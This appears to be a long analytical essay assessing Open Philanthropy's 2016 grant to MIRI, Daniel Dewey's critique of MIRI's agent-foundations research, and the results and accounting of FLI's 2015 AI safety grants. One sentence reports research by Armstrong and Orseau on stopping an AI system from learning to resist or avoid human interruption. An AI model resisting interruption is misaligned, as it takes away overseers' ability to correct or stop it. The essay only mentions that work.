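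### Why MIRI still got the money

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this because of the reviews, but it thought a reasonable person could defend any annual sum between nothing and $1.5 million. It settled on $500,000 partly because of the signal the amount would send to others. The amount was close to what it expected to give strong, but not the strongest, academics in the field, and showed that it valued MIRI without wanting to meet all its needs.

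Open Philanthropy's main reason for giving MIRI any money was that its advisers might be wrong. MIRI had worked on these problems for years when hardly anyone else did, and few other funders would support such unusual mathematics. If the research turned out to be important, a grant could make a large difference, which made this a clear case of hits-based giving. Open Philanthropy also hoped that MIRI would bring more people and a wider range of ideas into the field, and that MIRI's new machine learning work, announced in May 2016, would turn out better.

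Open Philanthropy's other reasons for the grant had little to do with future research. It wanted to recognise that MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI the right goals since at least 2001. It also felt that it owed MIRI something for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. These reasons would have applied even if Open Philanthropy had been certain that the mathematics would produce nothing useful, so later failures in the mathematics can't show that the whole grant was a mistake.

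Open Philanthropy also saw a risk of harm, because it thought MIRI's blunt and eccentric communication had often made mainstream researchers dismiss AI safety, or avoid it for fear of being linked with MIRI. This was close to Karnofsky's worry that the field could become as disreputable as cryonics. Open Philanthropy still saw a strong chance of giving MIRI another grant the following year. Its stricter conditions applied mainly to the reassessment after two years, and any new kind of benefit would satisfy them.

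### MIRI's reply

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict what the reviewers would say. Soares expected most of them to be unenthusiastic. MIRI thought this would probably happen whether or not it had made real progress, because the reviewers did not have time for the long conversations needed to understand why the problems mattered.

If MIRI was right, the reviews are very weak evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewers have an 80% chance of being unimpressed by good work in this area and a 90% chance of being unimpressed by bad work. Someone who initially gave the work a 50% chance of being good should lower that to 47% after reading one unfavourable review.

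Soares gave probabilities for each paper, which makes it possible to compare his forecasts with what the outside reviewers wrote:

| Paper | Forecast: bad | Forecast: "meh" | Forecast: good | What outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-updating programs | 25% | 65% | 10% | Difficult, new and very well written |
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Probably correct but not very interesting |
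| Delayed results | 35% | 57% | 8% | Gaps in the proofs and little that was new |
| Unpublished draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |

He correctly predicted that most reviewers would be unimpressed. But a critic who thought MIRI's work was poor would have predicted the same, so the reviewers' reaction doesn't show whether he or the critic was right about the work.

His more specific predictions were less accurate. He gave the paper on self-updating programs only a 10% chance of a good reception, but it was received well. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer questioned the central proof of the paper on delayed results. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor wrote clarifications to fill the gaps. If the single review of the self-updating paper counts as good, the two reviews of inductive coherence as "meh",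 and the two reviews of delayed results as bad, then his forecasts for these five reviews were hardly better, by squared error, than giving each verdict a one-in-three chance. They look better if the last two also count as "meh", but either way five reviews are too few to say much about his judgment.

The reviews themselves are better evidence, and they suggest a good understanding of the work. The reviewers summarised the papers well, identified specific steps that needed more proof, and praised difficult work. Soares said he agreed with nearly all of the review by the person who thought a student could do the work in a day or two. Reviewers may not have cared about the problems because they lacked a shared background with the researchers, but that doesn't explain the gaps in the proof.

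MIRI had a stronger answer about which results mattered. Soares said that neither inductive coherence nor the paper on delayed results was very interesting alone. The first method respected logical relations between statements, and the second learned from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. Surprisingly, the simple versions of the two methods did not fit together. MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction, which Soares considered much more important. The outside reviewers could not take logical induction into account because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it secret and did not publish it until later in 2016.

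Soares later described the choice of papers as an honest misunderstanding. He had tried to warn Beckstead that these papers said little about the quality of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy thought he was warning only that outside reviewers would not understand them, and it still gave a lot of weight to its own advisers' opinions. Soares also blamed himself for explaining the programme badly. When Dewey wrote a summary partway through the process, they found many misunderstandings that neither had noticed.

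This makes MIRI's complaint about lost context more believable. But Dewey had earlier ties to MIRI, took the risks seriously and spent about 100 hours on the programme. If MIRI could not explain its work to him, it was unlikely to persuade many other AI researchers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, had warned Open Philanthropy against looking for difficult proofs. He expected the ideas that eventually made AI safe to be so simple that most reviewers would think they could have had them themselves, and he thought a very hard proof usually meant that MIRI was still confused about a problem. He may be right, but a reviewer still needs a way to tell a simple, important idea from a trivial one. Soares hoped that people would be able to judge MIRI's mathematical instincts better as it built up a record of solving or failing to solve problems.

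He also thought the papers were not the main source of disagreement. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making advanced AI safe without a theory of how it reasoned, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people built first. That change has not happened, and the leading systems of 2026 still come from deep learning.

### Dewey's essay

Open Philanthropy had promised to explain its doubts in more detail, and in July 2017 Dewey published a long essay about them. He presented it as his own current opinion. Colleagues, advisers and MIRI's staff had disagreed with parts of a draft, and sometimes disagreed with one another, and he thought he had very likely made some mistakes.

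He first set out the best case for MIRI's programme that he and Karnofsky could construct:

1. Advanced AI will have an enormous effect on the world, and people may be unable to correct some systems once they become capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes.
3. Even small mistakes could be catastrophic.
4. Researchers should therefore find such an account before anyone builds the system.

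Dewey saw this as an argument for basic science, which has often produced important discoveries nobody could have predicted. He agreed with much of it, including most of MIRI's criticisms of theories such as AIXI, but he doubted whether MIRI's kind of theory would supply the understanding designers needed.

Dewey's first doubt was whether the theory would apply to real machines. MIRI hoped to describe good reasoning completely, starting from a few basic principles. He knew of no case where such a description had helped anyone find, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. Two accomplished researchers had told him AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought this benefit was much weaker than the one MIRI promised. A theory of ideal reasoning might also demand too much computation, or use concepts that don't match what happens inside a neural network. He put the chance that the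 work would apply to advanced AI at roughly 25%.

Dewey was also troubled that few AI researchers supported the programme, although he knew that low support could be misleading. MIRI's work on decision theory had few supporters among philosophers, yet he thought it was a significant advance, mainly because the few philosophers he knew who had studied it seriously thought so. He could not discount the low support for highly reliable agent design in the same way, because the AI researchers who had studied it for Open Philanthropy were mostly unimpressed. Taking this into account, he thought there was about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build safe AI if researchers did little other safety work.

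Dewey's last doubt came from a competing approach, Christiano's proposal to train AI systems to reason in ways that people would demonstrate or approve of. Dewey thought there was about a 75% chance that something like this was more promising than MIRI's programme. Such a system would not need to understand human values perfectly. As long as it knew that people would want it to ask for instructions and not to deceive them, they could correct its other mistakes later. If this worked, MIRI's theory would have little to add, so Dewey lowered his estimate to about 10%.

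Dewey said that serious problems with Christiano's approach would make him more hopeful about MIRI's. These judgments were therefore not independent, and multiplying 20% by the remaining 25% to get 5% would give too low a figure. His 10% assumed that the theory would reach maturity, so the chance that MIRI would get that far and the theory would then help was below 10%.

### The best answers to Dewey

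Soares replied that Dewey had summarised MIRI's reasons fairly well, but wanted to change the claim about small mistakes. He was worried about early design choices that look harmless and are very hard to undo, and did not think that every minor bug would cause a disaster. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and decades later this was still a major source of security holes. Soares expected an AI project without the right theory to get stuck more often than to cause a catastrophe.

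He also thought AIXI was a poor test of what theory could do for practical AI. It mostly combined ideas researchers were already using, so it was unlikely to teach them much. Probability theory was a better comparison, since machine learning researchers use it to understand and justify their methods. That comparison shows that abstract theory can help, but leaves open whether MIRI's theory will.

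Another commenter answered Dewey with an example from ordinary programming. When several programs share the same data, they can overwrite one another's work or wait for one another forever. Programmers use temporal logic, a branch of mathematics, to state exactly what must happen, for example that every waiting program eventually gets the data. Temporal logic doesn't help with screen design or memory use, but it makes one difficult part of the work much easier. MIRI's theory might be useful in the same limited way. Dewey found the comparison interesting, and it is a good answer to his complaint that MIRI's descriptions might never fit a whole AI system.

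The independent researcher Wei Dai questioned the comparison with Christiano's approach. Dai estimated that people had discussed MIRI's work in public at least ten times as much, so Christiano's ideas might look better only because fewer people had looked for their faults. Christiano called this a reasonable concern but said that his proposals were more concrete and therefore easier to criticise, and that he expected many of their problems to arise in MIRI's approach too. Dewey replied that although much less had been written about Christiano's approach, he found the case for it easier to understand. Dai suspected this was because nobody had yet made Christiano address the hardest objections. One such objection was that an AI system using only methods its human supervisors approved of might lose out to rivals that used anything that worked.

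Even at 10%, Dewey wanted someone to keep working on the theory, because other funders were unlikely to pay for it and MIRI was ready to use the money. He saw less value in the work for field-building, since it attracted few AI researchers. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this work and had mixed feelings about helping it expand. Open Philanthropy nevertheless began making larger grants to MIRI that October.

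### Which case for the research was Dewey answering?

Part of the trouble was that people gave different reasons for doing the same research. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) identified four.

The most modest argument for the research is "incidental utility", the claim that it will teach people something useful about safety, though not necessarily that it matters more than other work. This claim is easy to defend, although Dai had argued that better theories of decision-making could do harm by making AI more capable sooner. But a funder can't use it to decide how much to spend.

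MIRI's staff most often justified their research as "deconfusion". They argued that researchers are too confused about what reasoning and goals are to state the safety problem properly, and that becoming less confused would help with many different dangers, even without a complete theory. Critics reply that other safety research also clears up confusion, or that a loose theory is of little use to engineers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that people can't rely on a loose theory when there are several steps between it and the machine they are building.

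The other two cases require an exact theory. In the "precise specification" case, researchers would use it to design at least one system that they thoroughly understood. In the "prediction" case, they could use it to work out how any AI system would behave, including a neural network that somebody else had built. The prediction case is much more ambitious, and Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who had argued for it, though some critics seemed to think that MIRI had.

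They placed Dewey mainly among the critics of precise specification, because he doubted that even an exact theory would help anyone build a practical system. His argument is strong against the case for precise specification but weaker against deconfusion, since researchers could learn something useful from a theory they never apply directly to a machine. Dewey had included a version of this idea in his summary of MIRI's reasons, but his doubts about applying the theory concerned complete descriptions of good reasoning.

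The 2016 review was not well suited to testing deconfusion either. Its reviewers could say whether a proof was correct and roughly how hard it was, but five recent results gave them little basis for judging whether MIRI's researchers understood intelligence better than before. Rice and Manheim did not try to settle the dispute, but they found wide agreement that the field should support several approaches at once. This was also Dewey's reason for keeping MIRI's programme going, though he doubted it would work.

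## What the Future of Life Institute reported about its 37 projects

FLI's public reporting on its 37 projects mostly covered how many papers they had published and how many events they had held or attended. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, judged MIRI by asking specialists to read five pieces of work. FLI's paper count includes both of the MIRI papers that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found disappointing, on inductive coherence and on delayed results, and each counts the same as an article in *Science*.

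### The published counts

The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* credits the grant recipients with 43 "published, peer-reviewed papers" and 87 workshops "organized and/or participated in". A few months earlier, the *FLI September, 2016 Newsletter* had reported 45 scientific publications. FLI did not explain the difference.

The list at the back of the annual report contains only 42 papers. FLI's web page for the programme, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists the same 42 plus a technical report from Reykjavik University. The technical report is probably the missing forty-third paper, but it dates from 2013, two years before FLI chose its winners.

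Seven of the 42 entries name no journal, conference or workshop, so calling the list "peer-reviewed" was too generous. One of the seven is the working paper on logical induction, which Soares thought much more important than MIRI's other recent papers. Leaving out the papers without peer review would therefore have made the count more accurate but a worse measure of MIRI's achievements.

The figure of 87 workshops combines organising events with taking part in them. According to the text of the 2016 report, the grants paid for 15 workshops and five university courses, while the recipients took part in more than 60 workshops and conferences. Organising a workshop takes months and can bring together people who would not otherwise meet, whereas giving a talk at someone else's conference may take an afternoon and is routine for well-known professors.

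The programme page also lists some events more than once. In 2016 MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) held a 22-day series of talks and workshops, attended by more than 50 people from 25 institutions. The page lists the series among the workshops the grants funded, and again under four other recipients who took part. It is unclear whether FLI removed such repeats before it arrived at 87.

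The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) reports 33 papers and 118 conferences and workshops. This time the list is longer than the count, with 43 entries. Three were already in the 2016 list, one is a magazine article, and several are papers researchers had only submitted or were still writing. Adding 43 and 33 to get 76 papers would therefore be unreliable.

The two lists name 21 of the 37 grant recipients. The other 16 did not necessarily fail, since four received grants for conferences or teaching, and AI Impacts published its research on its own website. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) gives no count for the 2015 projects, although some were still receiving money. The programme's page now marks it as completed, but the list of results there stops in 2016.

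### What the counts can show

The 43 papers and 87 workshops are reasonable evidence that many of the teams were busy. Most projects began around September 2015, and by the end of 2016 their members had presented work at several leading AI conferences. Open Philanthropy quoted both counts in its own review, but only as a rough indication of how much contact researchers had had with safety ideas.

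The papers on the list are poor evidence of what the grants caused. Owain Evans's team had two papers out by December 2015, about three months after most projects started, and several others appeared at a conference in February 2016. Researchers usually submit conference papers months in advance, so some of this work had probably begun before the money arrived. The grants may still have helped the teams finish it or take it further.

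FLI could have learned more by following the applicants it turned down. About 75 applicants reached the final stage, and nearly 40 of them were rejected, about as many as won grants. If the rejected finalists had gone on to publish much the same research with other funding, the grants would have made little difference to the research itself. If most of them had dropped the subject, that would have been good evidence for the programme. The comparison would have been imperfect, because the panel chose the proposals it thought strongest, but far more informative than a longer list of papers.

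Counting papers also treats them all as equally relevant. One of the 42, from Stuart Russell's team at Berkeley, introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this model, a person and a robot both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the robot has a reason to learn from the person's behaviour and the person has a reason to teach it. Another paper, from Stefano Ermon's team at Stanford, improved a method for estimating how many solutions a logical problem has. In a note on the paper, FLI explained that the method could make reasoning with probabilities more robust. This work is much less directly linked to advanced AI than Russell's, and critics later asked whether such projects were ordinary computer science under a new name.

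The 2016 report has a similar note for every paper, describing how that paper might make AI safer. The notes explain why FLI thought each paper belonged on the list, but they don't show that anyone had used the results.

Some of the material on the programme page comes directly from grant recipients, and parts of it are still in the first person. In an account of a 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning, the writer judges that a research community "is coalescing nicely" around the subject and that the work is excellent. This may well have been true, but recipients had an obvious reason to send favourable reports, because the Future of Life Institute paid for most projects in yearly instalments and had announced in its 2015 report that projects would continue to receive money "if successful".

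### How much money the teams received

FLI has given different totals for the grants. Its July 2015 announcement gave "about $7 million", its 2015 and 2016 annual reports both give $7.1 million, and the programme page now gives $6.5 million. The 37 amounts listed in the 2015 annual report add up to $6,704,830.

Rounding explains the figure in the announcement and the "nearly $7m" in the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*. The planned $6 million of Musk's money plus Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 comes to $7,186,000, which is close to the $7.1 million figure, so FLI may have counted all the available money as awarded. The announcement's headline gave $11 million, which fits Musk's entire $10 million gift plus Open Philanthropy's contribution.

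The $6.5 million is harder to explain. The 2015 list shows the amounts FLI recommended, and a team whose later instalments were cut or cancelled would have received less. As a rough check, multiplying each year's spending in FLI's accounts by the share that went to AI research gives about $2.6 million for 2015, $2.2 million for 2016 and $1.2 million for 2017. That makes about $6 million, and some first-round projects received more in 2018. The published figures are too rounded to settle the matter, but they fit $6.5 million better than $7.1 million.

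### AI Impacts

AI Impacts, which studies when AI might match human abilities and what would follow, received one of the smaller grants. Katja Grace, who led the project, wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that the $49,310 was for a year's work from September 2015. Together with $8,700 from FHI, it would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. She added that AI Impacts was "no longer in urgent need of support". This suggests the grant mattered to its survival, although MIRI, its host, might have found the money elsewhere.

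The summary FLI published described two main lines of proposed work. One was to compare the brain with supercomputers by estimating how quickly each can pass signals through a network of connections. The other was to collect historical cases of sudden technological progress to help judge whether AI might advance in jumps.

Grace's best-known work from this period was something else, a survey asking AI researchers when they expected machines to outperform people. She was lead author of the resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and her co-authors included Evans, who had his own FLI grant. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that the paper came 16th in Altmetric's 2017 ranking of the most discussed academic papers in all fields. The ranking doesn't measure the quality of the forecasts.

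The survey took place in 2016, when FLI's money was supporting AI Impacts, so the grant probably helped. But the summary contained no reference to a survey, only a plan to start "several new projects". FHI, where Evans worked, described the result as an FHI paper. FLI left it out of its 2017 publication list and count, although it was probably the most widely discussed paper by any of its recipients that year. If the grant did make the survey possible, it was very good value, at less than 1% of the programme's money.

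### The Oxford–Cambridge centre

Nick Bostrom's $1.5 million grant created the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre at FHI. Under the grant proposal, the centre would develop policies that governments and companies could adopt to reduce the risks of advanced AI. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), FLI's profile of the centre, lists two workshops and three early papers. Bostrom wrote about the effects of openness in AI development, and Toby Ord drafted a paper on lessons from the atomic bomb. Stuart Armstrong and Google DeepMind's Laurent Orseau studied how to stop an AI system from learning to resist or avoid human interruptions.

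In a later addition to the profile, FLI describes GovAI, a research programme on the governance of AI, as the main programme to have "evolved from this center". The profile gives some evidence for this by listing, among the centre's unfinished projects, a group on the global politics of AI that Carrick Flynn was setting up with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Dafoe later directed GovAI with Bostrom.

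GovAI was slower to produce the promised policies. In 2018 it published a widely cited background report on China's AI strategy, but Jade Leung, one of its researchers, told FLI that it did not yet have robust, concrete recommendations for the near term. She thought the field still needed more basic research. Her answer shows that the centre was still far from its original aim three years after the award.

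The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave Dafoe's programme another $276,000 in 2018. The programme became the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was housed at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and later became independent. FHI closed in 2024. The centre that FLI funded therefore seems to have had a lasting successor, but it is much harder to say how much of GovAI's later work resulted from the original grant, because FHI had other donors and its staff worked on several programmes at once. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* records that the institute grew by a third that year, but this covers all its research, including work on biotechnology.

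FLI's profile also lists Cambridge's work to set up the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence among the projects of Bostrom's centre, but this item deserves less credit than the listing suggests. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), Cambridge had obtained a separate grant of just over $15 million for the Leverhulme centre, ten times what FLI gave Bostrom's. The proposal came from CSER, and the two centres planned to collaborate. FLI's money may have helped to build the relationships behind the Leverhulme centre, but it did not pay to set it up.

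### FLI's own verdict

In the 2017 annual report, Tegmark wrote that the Puerto Rico conference and the grants had helped to make AI safety a mainstream subject, which is a larger claim than any of the counts could support. He had written much the same about the wider movement in the 2015 report, which cited a *Washington Post* article that called 2015 the year it went mainstream.

If the change did happen in 2015, the funded research can't have caused much of it, because most projects had run for only about four months by the end of the year. The conference, the open letter and the news of Musk's gift are more plausible causes. The competition may also have helped by leading applicants to think about what they could do for AI safety. These would be real achievements, but FLI could have achieved most of this even if all 37 projects had failed.

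FLI had planned to spend the rest of Musk's money on the areas that proved most successful in the first round. When it opened a second competition in December 2017, it asked for work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at all intellectual tasks. It said that research on nearer-term safety was now "more firmly established", and Tegmark called general AI the most controversial and ultimately the most important topic. So FLI thought the field had changed, but it did not claim that the first 37 projects had shown which methods worked best.

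In the second round, FLI awarded $2 million to ten teams. Two of the team leaders, Evans and Ermon, had also won grants in 2015, and Dafoe's programme had grown out of the Oxford–Cambridge centre. FLI evidently thought well enough of these researchers to fund them again, although it was judging its own earlier choices.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since become more modest about the programme. *Our history*, a page on its website, gives the 2015 grants one sentence, calling them the world's first peer-reviewed grant programme for keeping AI safe, ethical and beneficial. FLI claims only that these grants came first, while the same page describes the principles from its 2017 conference as among the earliest and most influential in AI governance.

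## Open Philanthropy's 2017 assessment of the Future of Life Institute grants

Open Philanthropy tried to work out which of the 37 projects were promising and which would have gone ahead without its money, whereas FLI counted papers and workshops. It published its conclusions in April 2017, about a year and a half after most of the projects began. It put far less work into this assessment than into its review of MIRI, and admitted that it had not evaluated the projects in depth. Its opinions of them came mainly from Dewey and Howie Lempel.

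Open Philanthropy asked whether it had been able to take part in the competition as it had hoped, whether the competition had done the good it expected, which projects its own money had funded, and what it had learned. It left out most of the projects' names so that its rough impressions would not harm anyone's reputation, but this prevents outsiders from checking most of the judgments.

### What the prospect of a grant achieved

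Open Philanthropy had considered contributing partly because it expected FLI to give a potential funder more say in the competition, and it largely got that say. Dario Amodei joined the review panel. Lempel helped with the final decisions and asked for changes in how FLI communicated with applicants, and he believed FLI made most of them. Some applicants were confused about how much of a grant their universities could take for overheads, which FLI had capped at 15%, according to Open Philanthropy. Others worried about who was on the panel, or about FLI's decision to make smaller grants to more people.

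Lempel also helped fit budgets to the three-year schedule that came with Musk's gift. Open Philanthropy thought about ten projects would probably have lost something without his help.

At the end of the first round, Amodei argued for 11 proposals, and ten of them advanced. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that those ten would not have advanced without his support. Four eventually won grants, and the panel rejected four. The other two were either also rejected or had already withdrawn, but Open Philanthropy's notes were unclear on which.

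Open Philanthropy took the four successes as a sign that Amodei's presence had helped. About half of all finalists won grants, so four out of ten is close to the normal rate, and four out of eight would match it. That is a respectable result for proposals that the other reviewers had apparently been ready to drop, and it suggests that reviewers in the first round were rejecting some proposals about as strong as those they kept. But it is little evidence of how the research turned out, because the panel was judging plans. If Amodei also had a say in the final round, that round wasn't a fully independent check on his earlier choices.

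The competition also had a limited budget, so a proposal that Amodei rescued could take money that would have gone to another finalist. The benefit of rescuing it was therefore the difference in value between that project and the one it displaced, which Open Philanthropy did not try to estimate.

When Amodei made his case, Open Philanthropy had raised the possibility of a grant but had not committed any money. In principle, it could have had the same influence without giving anything, though FLI would have been unlikely to welcome its advice again. The four projects therefore support Open Philanthropy's decision to get involved in the competition more than its decision to spend $1,186,000 on it.

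Open Philanthropy mentioned two other possible benefits with less confidence. The work might have strengthened the relationship between Lempel and Dewey, who later joined its staff, and it might have deepened Amodei's engagement with AI safety. There is no evidence that it influenced Amodei's career, and he was already advising Open Philanthropy when the applications came in. But he later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so even a slight influence could have mattered more than most of the 37 projects.

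### How Open Philanthropy sorted the projects

Open Philanthropy assessed the projects in five groups. Two of the grants went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, and SPARC, a summer programme CFAR ran.

| Group | Number | Open Philanthropy's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the field | 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| Other promising projects | 9 | It might have funded them itself, and they probably needed FLI's money |
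| Policy and strategy | 6 | It probably would not have funded them, and some might have happened anyway |
| People and groups in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to do similar work without the competition |
| CFAR and SPARC | 2 | Likely to be valuable |

These numbers add up to 29, which leaves at least eight of the 37 projects without an opinion, and more if any project was counted in two groups. Open Philanthropy did not say which projects it left out or whether the groups overlapped. They could easily overlap, since a strategy project at Oxford might also belong to someone in effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy classed its later grants to CFAR and SPARC as effective altruism grants.

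Open Philanthropy had a clearly favourable opinion of at least 13 projects, about 35% of the total. It thought that four would help the field and that nine were promising enough for it to consider funding, though Dewey had fairly low confidence in these judgments. These projects had not yet succeeded in Karnofsky's sense. If they all did, 35% would be an excellent success rate for a funder that expects most of its grants to fail.

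The groups also can't serve as a ranking, because Open Philanthropy applied a different test to each. It judged the first four by their effect on the field. For the nine, it asked whether it would have funded the work and whether the work needed the money, so this group is the most informative about counterfactual impact. It assessed the eight projects in effective altruism mainly by whether similar work would have happened anyway, so one of them could have produced the programme's best research without the assessment showing it.

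Open Philanthropy had since made its own grants to CFAR and SPARC, and it expected FLI's grants to them to be valuable for similar reasons. Karnofsky put Open Philanthropy's 2016 grants to the two at $1.4 million, compared with $111,757 for CFAR and $88,050 for SPARC in FLI's published list. The larger grants show that Open Philanthropy still believed in these organisations, but they are not evidence of what FLI's grants achieved.

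Readers can't tell which six projects are in the policy group, because FLI's list has more than six that could count as policy or strategy, including work on legal liability, autonomous weapons, the economic effects of AI and forecasting. The group may include Nick Bostrom's $1.5 million centre at Oxford, the largest grant. If so, Open Philanthropy was saying that it would probably not have funded the centre directly, although in 2016 it recommended about $2 million for the institute that housed it.

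Open Philanthropy could also have checked its expectations from 2015. That year it named several subjects it found especially promising, though with low confidence, including making AI systems easier to understand, helping them cope with unfamiliar conditions, and forecasting. It also expected early work on how machines could learn human values to be useful, and named the projects of Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano. In 2017 it did not say how any of these had gone. Comparing the results with the 2015 list would have taken little extra work and would have tested its judgment much better than a new set of anonymous groups.

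### The eight marginal projects and what they cost

Staff read the first-year reports of the eight or so marginal projects and concluded that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

This result seems encouraging for the projects most likely to miss out if money was short, but it is hard to interpret because Open Philanthropy gave no comparable figure for the projects above the bar. If only three-quarters of those also went fairly well, the panel's ranking was a poor guide to which projects would succeed, and an even larger pool of money might have funded more projects of the same quality. If nearly all of them went well, the extra money was already going to weaker proposals.

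The teams also wrote the reports themselves, when many projects had two years left and still depended on FLI for their next payment. A project can go fairly well by doing what its proposal promised without affecting the safety of advanced AI.

In 2015, Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the competition would have funded these proposals without its grant. By 2017, it accepted that some might have been funded anyway, leaving less money for other teams. The later view is more believable because FLI had already shown that it preferred many small grants to a few large ones.

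Dividing $1,186,000 by eight gives about $148,000 per marginal project. The table shows how this figure rises if some of the eight would have won grants anyway. The last column is based on three-quarters of the additional projects going fairly well, as six of the eight did.

| Funded anyway | Additional projects | Cost of each | Cost of each that went fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | $148,000 | $198,000 |
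| 2 | 6 | $198,000 | $264,000 |
| 4 | 4 | $297,000 | $395,000 |
| 6 | 2 | $593,000 | $791,000 |

The $148,000 figure is almost exactly the average size of FLI's research grants, so on the most favourable count Open Philanthropy paid the ordinary price for its extra projects. The larger figures overstate the cost of each extra project because they give no value to the larger budgets that other teams received. If FLI would have kept four of the eight projects by cutting those budgets, Open Philanthropy's money paid for the other four projects and also prevented the cuts.

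Those budgets may have been very valuable, because many teams had little money. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many of the projects lasted three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. FLI's advice to ask for less was probably one reason, and the cap on overheads would have left more of the money for research. Some teams may also have had other funders, who would then deserve part of the credit for the results. Open Philanthropy said it would look into the low costs, but it does not seem to have published any findings.

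Some of the eight projects might also have received funding from outside the competition. If two would have won FLI grants anyway and two of the remaining six would have received money from another funder, only four depended on Open Philanthropy, at about $297,000 each. Open Philanthropy's support would also have left the other funder with money for something else, whose value nobody can know.

Open Philanthropy also claimed most of the credit for the four projects that Amodei had helped through the first round. It did not say whether any of them were among the eight, so the total it claimed was between eight and 12 projects. If the total was 12, Open Philanthropy's spending falls to about $99,000 per project, but Musk's money would have paid for the additional four.

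### Effects beyond the projects

Open Philanthropy believed that the competition had led AI researchers in neighbouring fields to think about what they could do for safety, made the subject look more legitimate and opened new lines of research. It was unsure how large these benefits were, and the only figures it gave were FLI's counts of papers and workshops. It judged that its own share of them was probably fairly small because the competition would have gone ahead without it, though its money and its presence as a second funder might have added something.

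This concession is significant because the grant's main purpose was to help the field grow. The case for Open Philanthropy's own contribution therefore rests largely on the marginal projects and on the advice of Amodei and Lempel.

Open Philanthropy listed some more specific effects. The best supported is a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt organised at a major machine learning conference in 2016. FLI's grant helped pay for the workshop, which Open Philanthropy thought had been good for the field.

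Russell had urged the National Science Foundation (NSF) to use language similar to FLI's in a call for research proposals. Open Philanthropy reported that an NSF programme director had contacted him partly because of FLI's open letter, but did not know whether the grants competition had also played a part. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015), dated 28 August 2015, announced that the agency intended to support research on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. The research FLI funded can't have prompted this letter, because FLI had chosen its winners only about two months earlier and most of the projects were just about to begin. The open letter, which FLI published before Musk announced his gift, is a more likely influence.

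Open Philanthropy's third example was a DARPA programme on "explainable artificial intelligence". It thought the programme might be related to the interest and press coverage around FLI's competition, but said it had no specific information about a causal link. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), by researchers who took part in the programme, says a primary motive was to make the most advanced AI models usable by explaining how they worked, without making them perform worse. The explanations were meant for the systems' users as well as developers. This is the participants' account and doesn't cover everything that influenced DARPA's officials. One of FLI's winners, Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon, was also trying to make AI systems explain their decisions, and both projects may simply have been responses to a problem that many researchers had noticed.

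Open Philanthropy also thought that popular articles about AI risk had become somewhat more accurate and more sympathetic to people who worried about it. It did not know how large the change was or whether the competition had contributed. When Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 for general support in 2016, it doubted whether FLI's own news articles were likely to improve press coverage.

These examples are less convincing the further they are from the grants. FLI's money helped pay for the workshop, and there was at least a known conversation at NSF. But the links to DARPA and the press were guesses, as Open Philanthropy clearly said.

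### Worth the money, but perhaps not the time

Only Lempel gave an overall verdict. He believed the good done by Open Philanthropy's participation was worth the money it had contributed, but was less confident that it was worth the substantial time he had spent. Dewey broadly shared Lempel's impressions of how Open Philanthropy had affected the competition.

Lempel's doubt about his time matters as much as his approval of the spending. In 2016 Karnofsky had described senior staff time as scarcer than money at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy did not publish the number of hours, so nobody can properly include them in the cost. If the staff time had been worth $200,000, a figure invented for illustration, the cost of each of eight marginal projects would rise from about $148,000 to $173,000. The time could have been worth much more if Lempel would otherwise have found a much better grant.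 He did not say what else he might have done with the money or the time, so his verdict shows that he was fairly satisfied but not that the grant was better than the alternatives.

Open Philanthropy drew three lessons. It had become somewhat more worried that researchers might describe work they would have done anyway as safety research. It thought academics such as Russell might have more influence than it had expected over calls for proposals from agencies such as NSF and DARPA. It also thought FLI should have made multi-year grants instead of a series of one-year grants, because that would have made it easier for researchers and their universities to plan and hire.

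The worry about relabelled work is the most serious of these, but Open Philanthropy did not say how many projects had prompted it. The evidence does not fully support the lesson about Russell. Open Philanthropy had one example of his influence at NSF, was unsure what role the competition had played in it, and had no specific information about DARPA. The advice on multi-year grants, which Open Philanthropy called minor, is the best supported of the three. It rested on feedback from recipients and Dewey's experience of administering the grants.

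Open Philanthropy was satisfied enough to help FLI run another competition. In May 2017 it gave FLI $100,000 for general support and said the money would mainly go towards organising and administering a new request for proposals for technical research.

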